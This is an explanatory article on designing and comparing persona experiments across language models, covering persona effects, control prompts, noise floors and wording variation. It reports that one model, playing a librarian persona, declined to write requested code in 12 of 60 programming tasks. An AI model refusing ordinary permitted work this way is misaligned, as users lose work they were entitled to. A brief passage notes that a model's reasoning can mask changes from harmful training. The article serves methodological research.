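# Comparing persona experiments on language models across models and prompts

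## What persona experiments on language models measure

A persona experiment on a language model measures how the model's answers change when a researcher has it answer as a particular person or character, called the persona. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, picking one and adding it to the text. The researcher's description of the persona can be a single line, such as "You are a senior software engineer", or several paragraphs of biography. Researchers usually put it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation.

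The researcher prompts the model with a persona, asks it each question in a set several times, and converts the answers into scores. The researcher then asks the same model the same questions with a control prompt that leaves out the persona of interest. If nothing else differs, the change in the answers is the persona effect.

### One item, from prompt to score

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) wrote personality descriptions into the system prompts of several models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. For low conscientiousness, they told the model to respond "in a way that matches this description" and listed ten adjectives, including "extremely messy", "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless". They then presented a questionnaire item, "I get chores done right away", and asked the model to rate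 how accurately it describes the respondent, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The prompt ends with "RATING:", so the natural continuation is a digit.

The item about chores comes from the IPIP-NEO, a public questionnaire of 300 statements, 60 for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Agreeing with it counts towards conscientiousness, but agreeing with "I break rules" counts against it, so the researcher reverses the scale for that statement and a 5 becomes a 1. The trait score is the average over the trait's 60 items. If the conscientiousness score were 1.4 with the careless persona and 3.9 with the control prompt (invented figures), the persona effect would be a drop of 2.5 points.

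*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines the same quantity more formally. For a question x and a system prompt c, the model has a probability distribution over possible answers y, written π(y | x, c). A scoring rule s(x, y) gives each answer a number. The measured quantity is the mean of s over that distribution, which a researcher estimates by sampling answers and averaging their scores. The formula separates the system prompt, which the researcher controls, from the pattern in the answers, which the researcher has to measure. In ordinary use, "the persona" can refer to both, but they can differ, because a model can receive a full character description and show very little of it in its answers.

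### Origin and main uses

The best-known use of persona experiments is simulating survey respondents, which is usually traced to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022, published in a journal in 2023). They turned data on real participants in the American National Election Studies, such as race, gender, age, party and ideology, into short first-person backstories. Each backstory opened the text that GPT-3 was given to continue, with no separate system prompt. They then measured the probability that GPT-3 would continue "In 2016, I voted for" with the Republican or the Democratic candidate. The average probability of a Trump vote was 0.432, against 0.477 among the human participants. When they rounded each simulated respondent to a single vote, 87% matched the corresponding human's vote. Among pure independents, the match rate was 62%, and 53% in the 2020 data.

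Later work has made that early result look more fragile. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined the part of the study that compares patterns of association between survey answers. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the configuration (the model version, settings, prompts, answer format and scoring method). *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.4, and its samples still diverged meaningfully from the human reference. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed evidence on fidelity to human data.

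Other researchers give models psychological questionnaires. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave two personality tests to 18 models, varying the biographical snippet and the phrasing around each item in 1,250 combinations. They checked whether the scores formed the patterns that psychologists expect of a sound test, and the evidence that they did was stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. They could also raise or lower a trait with adjectives, a technique that Fitz and colleagues adopted. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cautions that questionnaire scores shift with paraphrase, item order and conversation history, so a persona that shows up on a questionnaire may not last through a long exchange. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*,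 Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models play 100 personas while answering a 30-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as harm, fairness and authority. Averaged over models, one persona raised the score for respect for authority from 2.55 to 4.58 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The remaining use is to give an assistant a character and study how it does its work. Fitz and colleagues used the personality questionnaire only to check that the models had adopted the personalities described to them. They mainly wanted to study performance on benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness and ethics. Low conscientiousness lowered scores on several of these, by amounts that varied by model. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role, such as "cardiologist", and ran each task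 with and without the role in eight models. With the role, compliance with checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight. Expert depth, which a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) rated against a checklist, rose by almost 20 points in the smallest Qwen3.5 model but did not rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

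### The terms a reader needs

Each result describes one specific release of a model. Releases with similar names can behave differently. With no persona, Costa and colleagues measured concern with purity at 2.55 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.35 for DeepSeek V3.1. Published work often omits details of this kind. In *Using AI for User Representation*, Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025) reviewed 27 articles from a neighbouring field, in which researchers mostly have models write profiles of typical users, and found that fewer than a third disclosed the models' settings.

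A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's parameters. The base checkpoint is saved after the first and largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A post-trained checkpoint has been trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, and is nearly always what the public uses. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared base and post-trained checkpoints in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After post-training, the average persona effect was 0.76 to 4.96 times as large as before, depending on the pair.

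Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The model computes a raw number, a logit, for every candidate. If z(n) is the logit of the digit n and T is the temperature, the probability of n among the permitted digits is

p(n) = exp(z(n)/T) / Σ exp(z(m)/T),

where the sum runs over all permitted digits m. Take a model whose logit for "4" exceeds its logit for "3" by exactly 1. At T = 1 it is about 2.7 times as likely to answer 4 as 3; at T = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely. Argyle and colleagues worked at 0.7 and Costa and colleagues at 0.1.

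Because answers vary by chance, researchers ask the same question repeatedly. Costa and colleagues asked every question 10 times under each persona, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. The standard deviation of a rating across repeats averaged about 0.31 points in DeepSeek V3 and about 0.01 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A one-point change between two single answers could well be luck in DeepSeek V3 but would rarely be luck in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeated runs measure only this sampling noise, not how the answers would change if the researcher phrased the question differently.

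Where a provider reveals the model's probabilities, the researcher can skip the repeats and read the answer probability directly. For a choice between A and B, Zhou and colleagues convert it to log odds, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

z = log p(A) − log p(B).

Log odds of 0 mean that answers A and B are equally likely, and negative log odds mean that B is more likely. The persona effect is the log odds z under one persona minus z under the other, where the two prompts differ in a single attribute, such as stated risk tolerance. If the cautious persona gives A a probability of 0.5 and the bold one gives it 0.8, the log odds go from 0 to about 1.39, so the effect is about 1.39. A weakness of this measure, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, is that the first-token probabilities can favour a different answer from the one the model would give if it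 wrote out its full response.

The last pair of terms, main effect and interaction, comes from experimental statistics. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 12 programming tasks, five times each, under four system prompts. One prompt had no persona. Another contained a biography of a research librarian, with no instructions on how to handle requests for code. The score is the share of automated tests that the code passed.

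| Model | No persona | Librarian | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.922 | 0.671 | −0.251 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.968 | 0.945 | −0.023 |

The main effect of the librarian persona is its average effect over the two models, −0.137. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, −0.228, which is so large that the average describes neither model. The difference is visible in the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 opened most of its replies with a disclaimer about being a librarian and wrote no code in 12 of 60 cases, while GPT-5.5 wrote the code. Salomon and colleagues had planned the test for an interaction across all four prompts in advance, and the interaction was significant for correctness. They counted the disclaimers and refusals only after reading the answers, so those counts are an observation from two models and one librarian persona.

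### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

A claim such as "the persona made model X less accurate than model Y" can be based on several different subtractions. Persona studies use four, and each measures a different effect.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Two personas in one model | Does this model answer differently as one character than as another, or than with no persona? |
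| Two wordings of one persona | Does this model's answer depend on how the researcher phrased the persona? |
| Raw scores of two models | Which model scores higher under the same prompt? |
| Persona effects of two models | Does the persona change one model's answers more than the other's? |

The first two are within-model comparisons: both prompts go to the same model version under the same settings. The other two are cross-model comparisons.

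The librarian experiment contains three of the four comparisons. Each row compares two personas in one model, counting the empty prompt as a persona. The score columns compare raw scores across models, and the last column compares persona effects. Under the librarian prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 0.274 higher than Claude Opus 4.8. It already scored 0.046 higher with no persona, and the remaining 0.228 is the difference between the two models' persona effects. Splitting the gap this way requires the no-persona scores as well as the librarian scores.

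*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares the prompt "You are a native {Language} speaker" with versions that add "who grew up using that language" or "who currently uses that language", across 100 questions and 12 languages. The main differences between persona answers and answers generated in the language itself had the same direction under all three wordings, but their size and statistical significance changed. The published averages pool two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and a small Gemma model, so they don't show whether wording interacts with model, with one model more sensitive to the phrasing than the other.

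On the moral questionnaire, models with similar raw scores can also have different persona effects, and vice versa. Costa and colleagues summarise each model's response to personas as the standard deviation of its average ratings across the 100 characters. With no persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout gave similar ratings on harm and care, 4.35 and 4.12, but their standard deviations across personas were 0.80 and 0.32. On fairness, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 Nano differed by about a point with no persona, at 4.97 and 3.95, but had similar standard deviations, 0.63 and 0.59.

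## Why a persona effect is measured within one model

The four comparisons differ in what remains after the researcher subtracts one score from another. Writing the score as a sum makes this exact. Let Y(m, w, p) be the average score of model m when the researcher gives it persona p in wording w:

Y(m, w, p) = b(m) + v(w) + a(p) + g(m, p) + e.

The baseline b(m) is the model's score with the control prompt. It reflects everything about the model that the researcher did not set, such as its training data, its default tone and how readily it gives extreme ratings. The wording term v(w) is the change in score due to phrasing, such as using "You are a nurse" instead of "Answer as a nurse would". The persona effect is the sum of a(p), which is the same for all the models under study, and g(m, p), which is model m's deviation from a(p). The term e is noise. With the control prompt (p = 0), a and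 g are zero by definition.

Statisticians use sums like this for model comparisons in general. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) splits a model's score on a question into an overall mean, an effect for the model, an effect for the question's group of related questions, and noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds terms for pairs of factors, such as model and question.

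### Three subtractions

Subtracting control from persona inside model A, with the same wording around both, gives

Y(A, w, p) − Y(A, w, 0) = a(p) + g(A, p) + noise.

The baseline and the wording term cancel, and what remains is model A's persona effect. Subtracting the raw scores of two models under the same persona gives

Y(B, w, p) − Y(A, w, p) = [b(B) − b(A)] + [g(B, p) − g(A, p)] + noise.

Here the common persona effect a(p) cancels and the baselines stay, which is close to the opposite of what a persona study needs. Subtracting one model's persona effect from the other's, a difference in differences, leaves

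g(B, p) − g(A, p) + noise,

which is the interaction.

Invented figures show how much the three results can differ. Two models choose between a safe and a risky option, first with a control prompt and then with a prompt to act as a bold investor.

| Invented example | Control | Persona | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, risky choices | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Model B, risky choices | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
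| B minus A | 35 points | 40 points | 5 points |

A researcher who ran only the persona prompt would find a 40-point gap and might well conclude that the persona makes model B far more reckless than model A. But 35 of those points were there before the persona. The persona added 10 points in model A and 15 in model B, so it accounts for 5 points of the gap. (Even the claim that the effect is larger in model B depends on the scale: in log odds, the order reverses.)

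Baseline gaps as large as the persona effect also occur in real data. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards high or low levels of each Big Five trait. They changed the activity of selected neurons instead of using a persona prompt. Before any steering, accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, ranged from 34% in Mistral to 48% in Gemma 2. Steering then raised the four-model average by 11 to 15 points, depending on the trait. Comparing raw steered scores across models would have mixed this persona effect with a baseline gap of about the same size. Chen and colleagues instead define the persona effect as a model's accuracy with the persona minus the same model's accuracy without it, on identical questions.

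### Asking the same questions in both conditions

A within-model comparison also lets the researcher pair the answers question by question. Some questions get risky answers under almost any prompt, and others get almost none. Using the same questions in both conditions cancels much of this variation, which would otherwise make the persona effect harder to measure.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how much precision this buys. For n questions, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in the two conditions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimated difference) is

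- unpaired: √[(s₁² + s₂²) / n]
- paired: √[(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂) / n]

where r is the correlation between the two conditions' scores across questions. With 200 questions, a standard deviation of 0.3 in each condition and a correlation of 0.8 (again invented), the standard error falls from 0.030 to 0.013. Without pairing, the researcher would need 1,000 questions per condition to get the same precision.

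Pairing works between models as well as within one. Miller derived the formula for two different models that answer the same questions, and pairing helps whenever the models tend to do badly on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, and with one answer per problem, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the problems and averaging repeated answers to each lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

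Two prompts in one model will probably correlate more closely than two models do, so the gain may well be larger within a model, but that is only a difference of degree. However precisely a researcher estimates the gap between two models' raw scores, the estimate still includes the difference between their baselines, b(B) − b(A), and only a within-model comparison cancels the baseline.

The difference between two persona effects is less precise than either effect alone. If each effect has a standard error of 0.013 and the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.019. In the invented example, model A's 10-point effect would be more than seven standard errors from zero, but the 5-point difference between the models would be fewer than three. A study can easily have enough questions to detect a persona effect but too few to tell whether the effect differs between two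 models.

### Repeated runs as a noise floor

A model gives somewhat different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a researcher will find a difference even when nothing has changed. The size of that difference is the noise floor, and a persona effect has to exceed it.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures the noise floor with a null test. He draws two independent samples from one unchanged model and checks that the difference between them is zero, within error. He studies how a model changes after further training, but the test works equally well for a persona study. He also notes that a constant bias in the judge model cancels in a before-and-after comparison, although the judge can still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

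Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, included the noise floor in their measurement. They asked for product recommendations, such as the best customer-management software, using 10 personas, 8 prompts and 3 model cells (a model at a given reasoning setting), with 10 runs of each combination. Each persona comes at the start of the user's message and describes the customer, so the model does not play it, but the logic of the comparison is the same.

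Jack and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of recommended brands as the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in at least one. To measure overlap within a persona, they split the 10 runs in half and compared the halves. To measure it between personas, they compared the sets for two personas on the same prompt.

| Model cell | Overlap within a persona | Overlap between personas | Difference |
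|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 0.467 | 0.346 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | 0.505 | 0.343 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 0.424 | 0.222 | −0.20 |

The persona effect is measured by the drop in brand overlap from 0.467 between two halves of the same persona's runs to 0.346 between personas. The 95% confidence interval for the drop excludes zero in all three cells. The 0.346 alone would make the effect look much larger, since about two-thirds of the brands appear in only one of the two personas' sets, but more than half of the brands also fail to match within a single persona. The drop probably underestimates the effect, because the within-persona sets come from five runs each and the between-persona sets from ten, and sets built from fewer runs tend to overlap less by chance.

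The table also contains a real difference in differences. Overlap between personas is 0.121 lower in Claude Sonnet 4.6 than in GPT-5.4 mini at high reasoning, which on its own suggests that Claude's recommendations depend much more on the customer. But Claude's lists also varied more from run to run under a single persona, where the overlap was 0.081 lower. That leaves a difference of 0.040 between the two persona effects, and their confidence intervals overlap. Claude also answered only 4 of the 8 prompts, so some of the 0.040 may come from the choice of prompts. The evidence that personas shift recommendations within each cell is good; the ranking of the cells is much less secure. (Jack and colleagues work at a company, Unusual, and draw marketing advice from the results, which is a reason to want an independent replication.)

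One noise floor may not suit every persona. Overlap within a persona ranged from 0.27 for a German finance manager to 0.65 for an American online retailer, perhaps because the retailer's description fits a narrower set of products.

Researchers can measure this floor more cleanly in models than in people. Wang notes that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, so a second answer is never fully independent of the first. A model that starts each run from a fresh context carries nothing over from the control prompt to the persona prompt, so the order of the conditions does not matter.

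Repeated runs also reduce the noise, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, answers are either right or wrong and the questions are spread evenly from easy to hard. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the set, and only adding questions reduces that part.

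Lowering the temperature can reduce run-to-run noise with less computation than repeated runs, but Miller advises against it unless the low temperature is itself of interest. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, each probability becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between questions, which repeats cannot reduce.

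### What subtraction does not remove

Subtracting the control result from the persona result leaves a(p) + g(A, p), and data from a single model can't separate the two terms. Fixing the model removes its constant, but as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* points out, its interactions with questions and prompts remain. These interactions can be large. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compares personas built from demographic facts with personas primed for the scenario. Switching from demographic to primed personas raised GPT-4.1's score by 7.4 points and lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's by 6.6. The average change across the two models is 0.4 points, which looks like no effect.

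Subtracting a model's baseline also doesn't remove ceiling and floor effects. In the invented example, a cautious persona could lower model A's rate of risky choices by at most 5 points, but model B's by up to 40. Chen and colleagues' data show a real case on BBH, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, where steering towards low extraversion lowered the four main models' scores by an average of 39.5 points. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored only 11.7% on BBH without steering, so its score could not have fallen that far, and a small drop would not be evidence that personas affect small models less. When Chen and colleagues compare models of different sizes, they divide each effect by the model's baseline, which helps with floors but not with ceilings.

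Adding text to a prompt can also change a model's answers, whatever the text is about. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of an expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0% overall, and the shortest version lowered it least. The added instructions themselves are at least as plausible a cause as the idea of an expert, which has no obvious reason to make a model less knowledgeable. Kaplan has a more extreme example, from a model he had trained on harmful advice. Its answers looked normal when it reasoned first. Meaningless filler in place of the reasoning hid roughly half as much of the change from training as real reasoning did, though Kaplan treats that estimate as less certain.

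A similar pattern appears without any added text. All ten of Chen and colleagues' personas raised the average IFEval score and lowered the average BBH score. High and low extraversion are opposites, so a shift that they share must come from something the interventions have in common, not from the level of extraversion. The shared shift also varies by method. Ji and colleagues, who assigned roles in prompts, found that compliance with checkable instructions *fell* in all eight of their models. A researcher can remove the shared part by subtracting the low-trait score from the high-trait score, without using the baseline. Chen and colleagues also do this, and find an average absolute gap of 12.0 points for openness and 4.0 for neuroticism. With prompted personas, a control prompt that resembles the persona prompt in length and form serves a similar purpose.

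The hardest problem is that a prompt can change more about a character than it mentions. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in simulated users. Suppose a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach speaks technically, the model may start to write as a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, as someone less active. Both simulated users start with the same description, but they are different people by the time the researcher asks how satisfied they are. In a randomised trial with human subjects, the coach could not change who the participants were before the trial.

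The same objection applies to a persona prompt. If a researcher adds "you are comfortable with risk", the model may also answer as if the character were young, male or rich. The within-model comparison still correctly measures the prompt's effect on the answers, but it does not show that risk tolerance alone produced that effect.

As a check, Lin and colleagues propose negative control outcomes, which are questions about the character whose answers should stay the same in both conditions, such as what race the character is. They measure the distance between the two distributions of answers by adding up the absolute differences in probability and halving the total. If 50% of the characters were men under one prompt and 70% under the other (invented figures), the distance would be 0.2. Chance alone keeps the distance above zero in small samples, so this check needs its own noise floor. Lin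 and colleagues found that answers to these questions shifted in several major model families. Writing the missing attributes into both prompts reduced the bias when the attributes were directly relevant to the outcome, but adding loosely related attributes helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

### What one model can show about others

One objection to this approach is that a persona effect in one model is no evidence about any other model. *LLMs on Drugs* (2025), which tested personas such as a drunk or cannabis-using speaker on 100 science questions per condition, lists its reliance on a single model among its limitations. Using a single model seems to be common. Among the 27 articles on user profiles that Salminen and colleagues reviewed, only 6 (22%) used more than one model, and one of those 6 used two image generators. GPT models made up 76% of all model uses. Only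 7 of the 27 articles used personas for prediction, such as predicting a persona's answers, so the figures may be different for persona experiments.

The objection is right about generality, because an experiment on one model measures a(p) + g(A, p), and if g is large, the result may not hold for other models. But someone about to deploy that model needs to know exactly this sum. One model is also enough to refute a universal claim, such as the claim that personas never affect accuracy.

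The objection doesn't justify comparing raw scores. Running the persona prompt in five more models, without a control prompt in each, adds five unknown baselines and still doesn't reveal the persona effect in any of them. The solution is to repeat the same contrast between persona and control prompts within each model. The average of the effects then estimates a(p), and their spread, beyond what noise would produce, shows how much g varies. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide, also advises researchers to track results across model families and versions.

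*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) follows this design. It replays the same 100 scripts of user messages, each 100 turns long, to three models, and runs every script with a default, a sarcastic and a cold persona. Each sarcastic or cold run can therefore be compared with the same model's default run on the same user messages.

The first 12 configurations in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) all use GPT-4.1 and vary mainly how much the persona prompt contains, from nothing to a full description. Eight more change the model and either hold the amount of persona information constant or use a model's default set-up. The GPT-4.1 series can isolate the effect of persona information. Comparing a full-persona score from GPT-5 with one from DeepSeek compares only raw scores, and comparing persona effects also requires both models' scores with an empty persona.

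Repeating the contrast in a handful of models also has limits. Chen and colleagues report how often a model's effect has the same sign as the four-model average. The signs agreed every time on BBH, 98% of the time on IFEval, and about 75% of the time on two other benchmarks. The 75% figure is weak evidence that an effect is common to the four models, because each model's effect is part of the average it is compared with. Even if the four effects were pure noise around zero, about two-thirds of them would share the sign of their average.

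## Choosing control prompts and persona wordings

A persona effect is the difference between a model's results with a persona prompt and its results with a control prompt, so it depends on the control as much as on the persona. Researchers use four main kinds of control, and each removes a different factor from the comparison.

| Control prompt | What remains in the difference |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | Everything the persona prompt adds: the character, the extra text and the instruction to play a role |
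| A neutral line, such as "You are a helpful assistant" | The character and most of the extra text |
| A persona or passage of equal length with irrelevant content | The persona's content, minus whatever the irrelevant content does |
| The opposite value of the same attribute | The gap between the two values, plus anything the model associates with them |

An empty prompt is the right control for someone deciding whether to add a persona to a product that has none. But it is weak evidence for what caused a difference, because adding a persona changes several things at once. In one simulation in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), simulated readers with persona descriptions accepted a combined revision of an engagement letter 17.25 percentage points more often than a revision of the liability terms alone, but without the descriptions they accepted it 15.50 points less often. The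 researchers also assembled the prompt differently when they left out the personas, and they acknowledge that the reversal may not come from the personas alone.

A neutral line gives the control the same form as the persona prompt. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) used 30 such lines: "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases written by GPT-4. They tested these, 162 personas and an empty persona on seven models, which are now old. Accuracy under the 30 assistant lines stayed close to the no-persona baseline but varied much more across the personas. In GPT-3.5, the best and worst personas were 38.56 points apart on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. A range over 162 prompts would be about 30% wider than one over 30 even if rewording were the only cause, so comparing standard deviations is fairer. The design is still good because the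 spread among the paraphrases shows how much change to expect from rewording alone.

A control of equal length is meant to remove the effect of adding text, and it works best if irrelevant text has no effect of its own. The evidence for this is mixed. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a financial agent with a mandate that described its persona. Repeating the mandate at every step changed the model's behaviour about ten times as much as repeating legal boilerplate of the same length, and in opposite directions for different personas. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) had ten models choose between pairs of short options on 110 questions and scored how closely two sets of choices matched, from 0 to 1. Two runs of the same model under a generic assistant prompt matched at 0.979. Replacing that prompt with the model's own description of itself lowered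 the match to 0.918, and replacing it with unrelated prose of about the same length changed the choices only modestly less. The prose may have had more influence than the boilerplate because it was the whole system prompt, whereas the boilerplate was added to a persona already in place.

Details that seem irrelevant to the researcher may also affect the model's output. In *Principled Personas* (2025), performance often changed with the persona's name or favourite colour, even in models with 70 billion parameters. In *PsyAgent* (2026), the researchers made a control prompt by filling the persona's template with content from a mismatched source, which kept the average length almost identical (513.92 tokens against 514.27). They caution that this content may contradict the rest of the prompt, in which case the control has an effect of its own.

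Comparing personas with opposite values of one attribute avoids most of these problems, since the two prompts can be identical except for a phrase. But the difference between their results doesn't show which prompt changed the answers. If a bold persona takes the risky option 60% of the time and a cautious one 40%, the model's rate without either persona could be 60%, 40% or anything else. A neutral control in the same experiment measures that rate. Many personas, such as a nurse, also have no obvious opposite.

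### The librarian as a control

The librarian persona in the 480-completion experiment by Salomon and colleagues was originally a control. Its biography was as long as those of the other two personas, a thorough engineer and a minimalist engineer, but had no engineering content. If only engineering content mattered, the librarian prompt should have produced about the same results as no persona.

It did not in Claude Opus 4.8, so the estimated effect of the minimalist engineer depends heavily on the control.

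| Control for the minimalist engineer | Opus 4.8, reply length | Opus 4.8, correctness | GPT-5.5, reply length | GPT-5.5, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | −30% | −2.5 points | −25% | −0.8 points |
| Librarian | −13% | +22.6 points | −17% | +1.5 points |
| Thorough engineer | −40% | +2.8 points | −22% | +0.3 points |

Opus's code passed slightly fewer tests with a minimalist persona than with no persona. But a researcher who had used only the librarian as a control could have reported that the minimalist persona raises Opus's correctness by more than 22 points. In GPT-5.5, the choice of control hardly affects correctness.

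Most of Opus's drop in correctness with the librarian prompt came from 12 replies that contained no code. All 12 were to tasks that asked for a program from scratch, and 10 were to two tasks for which Opus never wrote code. The other 48 replies averaged 0.84, against 0.92 with no persona. Salomon and colleagues had planned a test of whether the librarian prompt was equivalent to no persona. Opus clearly failed it, and the result for GPT-5.5 was inconclusive.

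The correctness gap between the models is less certain than it looks, because the interaction for correctness was no longer significant (p = 0.116) when Salomon and colleagues accounted for the replies being clustered in 12 tasks. The interaction for visible reply length remained strong, but they made that measure their main one only after the run. The minimalist's effect on length is also hard to interpret, because the persona text includes the sentence "The code you write is usually shorter than your teammates." Opus and GPT-5.5 may have followed that sentence as an instruction. Salomon and colleagues did not run the same biography without it, which would separate its effect from that of the rest of the persona.

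### Why one wording is a sample of one

The wording term v(w) cancels when the same phrasing surrounds the persona and the control. The description of the persona has no counterpart in the control, so the effect of its phrasing stays in the estimate. Repeated runs can't remove it. If a researcher tests W wordings with R runs each, the standard error of the average persona effect is

√[σ_w²/W + σ_e²/(W·R)],

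where σ_w is the standard deviation of the true effect across wordings and σ_e is the chance error in a single run. Suppose σ_w is 5 points and σ_e is 10 (invented figures). One wording with 100 runs gives a standard error of 5.1 points. Ten wordings with 10 runs each cost the same and give 1.9. Worse, the researcher with one wording can't see σ_w at all, and would calculate a standard error of 1.0 from the repeated runs.

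Small changes in a persona's label can affect the results. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked their 193 prompts by how socially biased the answers were, averaged over the models. "Black person" came 79th and "African American person" 174th. The labels don't mean exactly the same thing, but many researchers would pick one without much thought.

The wording of the questions also adds variation. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, 2026) gave models two personality questionnaires with 71 questions in total, each answered on a 5-point scale. They asked the questions one at a time in 250 random orders, and separately tested 100 paraphrases of each question. The main comparisons cover 23 open models. The temperature was 0, so repeating an identical run would have given almost the same answers.

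Reordering alone still changed the answers. Larger models varied less, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answer to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points. A trait score on the Big Five questionnaire averages about nine questions, which would reduce a standard deviation of 0.3 to about 0.1 if the errors were independent. They may not be, because an early answer can shift several later ones in the same direction.

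Paraphrasing produced more variation than reordering alone in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones. In their 2025 preprint, Tosato and colleagues had reported a significant decrease in the smaller models, so the result for those models seems sensitive to the analysis. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made the smaller models much more variable and the larger ones less so. Order can matter only when the model sees its earlier answers, so asking each question in a new conversation removes order effects.

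The variation also depended on the persona. Tosato and colleagues found less variation with a Buddhist monk persona than with the default assistant, and more with a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia. The variation measured under a control prompt is therefore a poor substitute for the variation under a persona. Despite this variation, the clinical personas clearly raised scores on traits such as psychopathy. But each persona had only one description, so the study can't show how much those shifts depend on the wording.

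*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* compares three wordings of the native-speaker persona, and their effects were mostly consistent. The differences went in the same direction under all three wordings on 14 of 17 measures of linguistic style, and the three reversals involved only nonsignificant differences. All eight measures of practical guidance, such as planning and problem solving, were lower with the persona under every wording. The persona also reduced emotional expressiveness, but less so when the prompt said that the speaker "currently uses" the language.

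This was a fairly gentle test. The three prompts share the same opening sentence and differ by one clause at most. All three comparisons also subtract the same answers, the ones generated in the native language, so noise in those answers pushes all three in the same direction. With no true differences at all and equal noise everywhere, the three signs would agree about half the time. Fourteen of 17 is better than that, and the eight guidance measures are stronger evidence still. Together with the results of Tosato and colleagues, this suggests that a researcher can have some confidence in the direction of a large effect after a few wordings, but should not quote its size from one. (Whether a pattern fitted on one wording predicts the answers under another, as Zhou and colleagues tested, is a separate question.)

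### Whether the persona changes only what it should

A persona prompt about risk should change risky choices and leave unrelated ones alone. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this selective control in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. Testing it requires questions about both risky and unrelated choices, because a model unaffected by the persona would also make the same unrelated choices as before.

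In one example from Ren and colleagues, the persona either likes or avoids risk. The target question offers two sales regions with the same expected volume, one variable and one stable. The unrelated question offers two phone cases that differ only in colour, vivid tangerine and muted pewter. They measure the distance between answers the same way as Lin and colleagues and count anything above 0.15 as a shift, which here means that the model picks tangerine more than 15 percentage points more or less often.

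The unrelated questions were asked in three versions: one left the colour preference unstated, one gave a direction ("strongly prefers muted, understated finishes"), and one said the user has no consistent leaning. For a neutral user, the split between colours only has to stay the same when the risk preference changes. It doesn't have to be 50/50.

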